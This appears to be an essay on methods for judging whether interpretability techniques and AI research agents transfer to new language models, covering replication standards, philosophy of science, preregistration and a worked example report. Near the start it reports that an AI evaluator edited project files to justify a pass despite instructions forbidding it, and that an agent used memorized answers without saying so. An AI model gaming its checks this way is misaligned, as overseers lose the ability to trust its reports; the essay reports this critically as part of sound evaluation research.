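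The low failure rate for generalization is weaker evidence than it seems, because a finding needed only one confirmed example to pass the check on a new model, and the agent had up to three attempts to find a suitable model or set of inputs. If a false finding had a 30% chance of appearing to work on each attempt, it would pass about 66% of the time with three independent attempts. In some cases the agent checked only a broad claim, such as whether early layers had a similar function in the new model, and the human reviewers thought this was insufficient.

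Bai and colleagues also had to stop the evaluator from making its own adaptations. In early tests, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers then restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes.

### When a published answer is a poor test

Another way to judge an AI research agent is to see whether it reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this for six published circuits. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of each circuit and tools for running experiments, and asked it to explain what each component does. GPT-5 then compared Claude's explanations with the published ones. The agent appeared competitive with the human researchers, but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust that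 result.

The published explanation may be incomplete. Researchers who followed circuits through Pythia's training had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. The agent's experiments did not consistently support that label, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent against the published label would have counted a reasonable disagreement as a mistake.

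The agent may also remember the answer. Claude could list the heads of the IOI circuit and their roles without running any experiments. It didn't mention this knowledge during the analysis, and its explanations still didn't match the published ones perfectly, so the problem would have been easy to miss. Bai and colleagues suspect that memory also explains the IOI replication that was declared a success even though its circuit didn't work.

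A model can often guess the result of a study it hasn't memorized. Claude, given only a description of the task, proposed an algorithm close to the published one for tracking which object is in which box. Guessing is easier because few circuits have been well studied and their explanations have much in common.

To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with a shuffled version:

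result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

An agent that relied only on memory would do equally well at every noise level α. On IOI, accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise but fell sharply when α rose above 0.7, so the agent was using the results at least partly. The stable accuracy below 0.7 is harder to interpret, because the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise, or the agent may have filled the gaps from memory.

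Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them, so an agent gets no credit for checking whether a finding generalizes. Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of results as when it designed its own experiments, even though it could test its explanation on new kinds of sentences only when it designed the experiments.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. They swap part of the weights between two attention heads and see how much the model's predictions change. If the two heads do the same job, the change should be small. The measure rates how well an agent has grouped similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Groupings by human experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. An agent that had memorized the experts' groupings would also score well, so ruling out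 memorization would require testing it on circuits that nobody had described when its training data were collected.

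## Three standards for saying that a method transferred

Two researchers can agree on every number from a port and still disagree about whether the method transferred, because they require different things of it. At least three requirements are defensible:

1. Original settings: the method works on the new model with the values from the first paper.
2. Planned search: a tuning procedure written down beforehand, with a stated budget and stated data, finds settings that work on held-out data.
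3. Free redesign: the same idea works after the researcher has changed whatever she needed to change.

Turner and colleagues' anger vector did not transfer to Llama-13B with its original settings. They didn't search for new settings, so their experiment doesn't show whether the vector could have met either of the looser standards.

### Keeping the original settings

A success with the original settings is the easiest to interpret, because no search on the new model can have inflated the score, and a reader knows which settings to try on a third model. For example, Trott's study of previous-token heads used one attention measure with nothing to adjust, so choices made for individual models can't explain why the heads appeared at similar times. Few methods are that simple, though, and Trott's 36 models all came from one family.

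Insisting on the original settings can mean rejecting a useful method, such as the function vector that worked in Mistral-7B only with many more heads. It can also mean accepting a method that doesn't work, because it keeps any mistakes in those settings. DoLa passed on several newer models because its original scoring favoured long answers.

How much a failure should count depends on what the researcher expected. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study in which any outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim, so a success would raise confidence in the claim and a failure would lower it. If a failure would at most mark a limit of the claim, they call the study a generalizability test. They suggest that researchers ask whether a negative result would make them lose confidence. For the anger vector at layer 20, many would probably say no,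 because no theory predicts that layer 20 of Llama plays the same role as layer 20 of GPT-2-XL. In that case the experiment was a generalizability test, and a researcher who moves to layer 14 after the failure is still exploring.

Nosek and Errington don't think a replication has to copy the original procedure. They recommend close copying mainly when a theory is too vague to tell researchers which details matter, and theories in interpretability are usually that vague.

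They also describe a case where an unknown detail caused replications to fail. Otto Loewi showed that a frog's vagus nerve releases a chemical that inhibits the heart, but he and others later failed to repeat the result. He had used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs are much less sensitive to the chemical. The choice of layer in a port may matter as much as the season did for Loewi. But researchers accepted the seasonal explanation because further tests supported it, and a layer found by searching needs further tests too.

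### Planning the search

A researcher can make retuning a replication in Nosek and Errington's sense by deciding beforehand how she will retune and how she will judge the result. She might write that she will try all 32 layers at eight strengths on 200 prompts, and that she will count it against the method if the best setting fails on 500 other prompts. The choice of a new layer is then part of the test. Nosek and Errington warn against deciding afterwards whether a study was a replication, because people can then dismiss the failures and keep the successes.

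AxBench comes close to this standard because it uses a fixed search over strengths and separate instructions for scoring. Sparse autoencoders did badly, which shows that a method could fail under this procedure. Yavuz's test with two-step questions is a better example of planning across model families, because the rules stayed the same for all three models even though the neurons differed.

Philosophers of science have an idea similar to held-out data. According to *State of the field*, a review of the debate about prediction, evidence is "use-novel" if the scientist did not use it to construct the theory. Held-out prompts are use-novel evidence that layer 14 works in this Llama model. They are also use-novel evidence for the tuning procedure if the researcher fixed the procedure before working with the model. If she changed the procedure after seeing early results, she needs another model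 to test it on.

A planned search can still succeed where there is nothing to find. Sutter and colleagues' procedure for training flexible alignment maps would have passed on random networks even if someone had written it down in advance. The plan therefore needs a negative control, such as the same search on a random network, and the researcher should claim success only if the method does clearly better on the real model.

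The budget can also be too small. If the right strength lies outside the planned range, a good method will fail. That failure is still informative for anyone with the same budget, but it doesn't show that the method can't work.

### Redesigning freely

The tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues' trained version of the logit lens, is the best argument for allowing a redesign. It worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where anyone who insisted on the original would have given up.

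A redesign can also produce a success that means very little. Hahami and colleagues' version of the introspection test would have appeared to transfer to Llama-3.1-8B if they had not also asked unrelated questions and found a general bias towards answering "yes".

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell these cases apart by judging a series of theories instead of a single one. He called a change to a theory progressive if the new version makes predictions the old one did not and some of them come true, and degenerating if it merely explains away a failure.

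The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that Lakatos divided a research programme into a hard core, which scientists protect, and a belt of further assumptions, which they may change. When a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, followers of Newton kept the law of gravity and looked for another body that might be pulling on the planet. This protected the theory, but it also gave them a new prediction to check.

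For a steering method, the hard core might be the idea that a model represents anger as a direction in its activations. The choice of layer belongs to the protective belt. Suppose the anger vector fails at layer 20 of Llama but works at layer 14. Saying that anger is at layer 14 in this model explains the failure but predicts little else. The change becomes progressive if the researcher uses it to predict, correctly, that an untried vector for sadness will also work best near layer 14, or that the best layer in a larger Llama will be at a similar fraction of its depth. Such predictions are risky because the best layers for different vectors in GPT-2-XL were far apart.

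The tuned lens does well by this measure because Belrose and colleagues repeated the earlier logit-lens experiment and ran causal tests, either of which could have contradicted their claims.

An example from Lakatos's work on mathematics shows how a claim can lose its content. Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a solid. It holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6) but not for some solids with holes. A mathematician could exclude each counterexample until the theorem covered only "solids for which the formula holds", but it would then be true by definition and have no content. The same is true of the claim that "the method works on every model for which we found a working setting".

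Lakatos gave no deadline for giving up on a theory. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearest stars should seem to shift as the Earth moves, and astronomers were right to keep it even though they could not detect the shift for nearly three centuries. But someone who has to decide this month whether to rely on a ported method needs a stopping rule, and a fixed tuning budget provides one.

### A bad method or a bad port?

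When a method fails on a new model, the researcher has to decide whether the method doesn't work there or she ported it badly. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied the search for gravitational waves since 1972, calls this kind of problem the experimenter's regress. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) explains that experiments depend on skills nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign of a competent experiment is often that it gives the right result. If scientists disagree about what the right result is, they can't use it to tell good experiments from bad ones.

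Collins's main example is Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that his aluminium bars were detecting gravitational waves. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar slides on one of Collins's books, six other experiments detected no waves. Weber found fault with all six, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

Retuning the choice of layer can make the reasoning circular in the same way. If the anger vector fails at layer 20 and works at layer 14, the researcher concludes that layer 20 was a bad port. If it fails at both, she concludes that she hasn't found the right layer yet. She judges whether the method was ported competently by whether it works, so no result can count against the method.

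The circle is easy to break when everybody can recognize success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* describes another of Collins's examples, a physicist who struggled to build a type of laser that others had already built. Nobody doubted that such a laser could work, and a working one could vaporize concrete. Many steering experiments are similar, because anyone can read the text and judge whether the model sounds angry. A claim that two models use the same algorithm is more like Weber's, because researchers can see the algorithm only through the methods whose reliability is in question.

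Allan Franklin, who co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), thinks physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's result. Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs, and they tried his preferred analysis on their own data. Their detectors also picked up electrostatic test pulses of known energy, while Weber's did not. Collins replies that he never called the critics irrational. He says Weber could have held out longer by arguing that an electrostatic pulse doesn't act on a bar the way a gravitational wave does.

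Franklin's argument seems to me a better guide for ports, because each of those checks gave some evidence about an experiment's quality without assuming that gravitational waves were there.

### When retuning is calibration

One might object that retuning is ordinary engineering. A physicist adjusts a spectrometer in each new laboratory, and nobody says that the spectrometer therefore fails to generalize.

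In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a physicist adjusts a new type of spectrometer until it reproduces the Balmer series, a known set of lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. This standard is independent of the result she wants. Only after she stops adjusting the spectrometer does she measure the substance she is curious about.

Some ports have a standard of this kind:

- Meng and colleagues set the amount of noise for GPT-J from the size of its embeddings, without needing to know which layers would look important. A researcher could set a steering strength in the same way, as a multiple of the typical size of an activation.
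- Belrose and colleagues fitted each translator to the model's own final predictions, then used the lens to study something else.
- A researcher can check new patching code by looking for induction heads, which appear in many models, before she looks for anything unfamiliar.
- She can test a circuit-discovery algorithm on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program.

A researcher has no independent standard when she picks a layer because steering works best there, or an injection strength because a model most often reports an injected thought at that strength. Nobody knows how often Llama should report one, so a higher rate doesn't mean that the test has become more accurate, and held-out data will show only whether the rate is repeatable.

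A known standard can also be a poor substitute for the unknown case. Collins, quoted by Feiten, says calibration assumes that the substitute signal and the unknown signal have nearly the same effect. When researchers plant a quirk in a model, they know the right answer, but the quirk may be easier to find or steer than a habit the model picked up in ordinary training. Settings calibrated on planted quirks might therefore be wrong for ordinary habits.

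Sometimes researchers judge whether a method works by the same result they are using it to test. The physicist Morpurgo looked for particles with one third or two thirds of an electron's charge. At first his apparatus gave a continuous range of charges. He moved two plates further apart, got only whole-number charges and reported no evidence of fractional ones. Andrew Pickering, a critic of Franklin's view, stresses that Morpurgo adjusted the apparatus until it agreed with a theory he was prepared to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that many earlier experiments had found whole-number charges, so an apparatus that failed to reproduce them was faulty. That justifies the adjustment, but it doesn't by itself show that the adjusted apparatus could have detected a fractional charge. Similarly, a researcher who adjusts her patching setup until it shows name mover heads in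 a new model still has to show that the setup would not find them in a model without any.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before seeing any results. For a port, the researcher fixes the settings, or the search for them, before using the new model. The plan has to cover the prompts, exclusions and scoring as well as the hypothesis. Error Statistics' *For Statistical Transparency* (2016) argues that stating a hypothesis in advance can even encourage researchers to construct data that support it. The researcher also has to state what would count as failure, which is one of the things that *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds missing from many interpretability claims.

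Preregistration makes it harder to respond to surprises. If a software update makes the code steer only one prompt in each batch, the researcher must be free to repair it. She can allow for this by listing checks in the plan that don't involve the score, such as whether every prompt's activations have changed, and by reporting each repair. Preregistration is also hard to enforce, since anyone can download Llama and try the method privately before publishing a plan. Testing on a model released after the plan avoids this problem, but the researcher has to wait for that model.

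Equal tuning budgets make the comparison between a method and its baseline fairer. If a researcher tries 256 settings for her method and one for the baseline, selection bias can raise only the method's score. Testing on held-out data removes that bias, but her method will still fit the new model better than the untuned baseline does. Giving the baseline the same budget roughly doubles the amount of tuning.

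It is often unclear what "equal" tuning means. Steering has a layer and a strength to search, while prompting has unlimited possible wordings and no numerical settings. The researcher could match the number of options tried, the computing time or the hours of human work, and each choice could favour a different method. A shared recipe avoids tuning each method separately but may suit one better than another. It is probably best to report scores at several levels of tuning, including none.

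When a choice should make no difference, the researcher can report the results for every reasonable option. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) call this a multiverse analysis. They reexamined a study that found (p = 0.012) that the relation between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had to decide, among other things, which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile and whether a woman who was dating one partner counted as single. Steegen and colleagues combined the reasonable options into 120 versions of the data. The effect was statistically significant in only 7 of them.

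The scoring rule, the judge and the choice between equivalent prompt sets are good candidates for a multiverse analysis of a port. The layer isn't a good candidate, because nobody expects a steering vector to work at every layer, so failures at the wrong layers wouldn't be evidence against it. Leaving the layer out also keeps the analysis manageable. Crossing the 24 ways of running a patching experiment with 256 settings would give 6,144 combinations.

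Researchers often disagree about which analyses to include in a multiverse. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe two groups that analysed the same data on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One concluded that any association was small. The other questioned some of the choices, ran its own multiverse and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being. Rohrer and colleagues also warn that the analyses in a multiverse may answer different questions. This is a serious problem for circuits, because the kind of ablation partly defines the task.

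Readers can also misread a multiverse analysis by treating the share of versions that show an effect as the probability that the effect is real. Even if 90 of 100 versions show it, many of them may share the same flaw. Rohrer and colleagues think a multiverse analysis works better for criticizing a result than for establishing one.

The last remedy is to report every model tried. If a method worked on three of the eight models a researcher tried, and she reports only those three, readers can't estimate how it will do on a ninth. The safest rule is to count a model as tried if she saw even one score on it. Reporting them all takes little extra computing, since she has already run the experiments. But some of the failures will come from models that can't do the task or from code she never debugged, and she has to either investigate them or publish results she can't explain.

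### A report for an invented port

As an example of what a full report could contain, suppose a researcher has a steering vector that makes model A write favourable film reviews, and she wants to know whether it works on three newer models, B, C and D. Before running any of them, she publishes a plan to count the port as successful if steering raises the share of favourable reviews by at least 15 percentage points on test prompts. She also defines "the original layer" as the layer at the same proportion of the model's depth.

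For model B, the report lists each choice:

| Choice | Model A | Model B | How she chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt pairs used to build the vector | 100 | 96 of the same pairs | Kept, except for four pairs whose prompts differed in length after B's tokenizer split them |
| Token positions | All | All | Kept |
| Judge and scoring rule | One language model, favourable or not | Same | Kept |
| Layer | 6 of 24 | 14 of 32 | Searched all 32 |
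| Strength, relative to the typical activation | 0.5 | 0.8 | Searched 8 values |

The search covers 32 × 8 = 256 settings, so a reader needs 8 bits of instructions to reproduce the result. The researcher scores every setting on 200 tuning prompts, then runs the best one once on 500 test prompts about different films. She gives the baseline, an instruction to write a favourable review, the same budget of 256 wordings. As a negative control, she repeats the whole search with a random vector. These are the shares of favourable reviews:

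| Condition | Tuning prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 51% |
| Steering, original settings | 53% | 52% |
| Steering, best of 256 settings | 81% | 77% |
| Random vector, best of 256 settings | 58% | 50% |
| Instruction, first wording | 77% | 78% |
| Instruction, best of 256 wordings | 87% | 84% |

With its original settings (layer 8, strength 0.5), the vector does almost nothing on model B. After tuning, it raises the share of favourable reviews by 26 points on the test prompts, and 25 of those points come from the search. The drop from 81% on the tuning prompts to 77% on the test prompts is a rough estimate of selection bias, since the two sets may also differ in difficulty. The random vector's 8-point gain on the tuning prompts disappears on the test prompts, so the search alone doesn't explain the vector's success.

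The comparison with the baseline instruction depends on how much tuning each method gets. The tuned vector beats the first wording of the instruction by 4 points on the tuning prompts, but it trails the tuned instruction by 7 points on the test prompts.

The researcher then keeps the layer and strength fixed and repeats the test with two judges, two scoring rules and three sets of prompts. Across the 12 combinations, the gain from steering ranges from 17 to 29 points, always passing her threshold. The same search succeeds on model C, where the share of favourable reviews on the test prompts rises from 48% to 70%, but fails on model D, where it rises only from 52% to 57%.

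Her abstract could then read: "With its original settings, the vector had almost no effect on model B. After we searched 256 settings, using 200 scored prompts per model, it worked on two of the three models we tried, but a tuned instruction worked better on model B."
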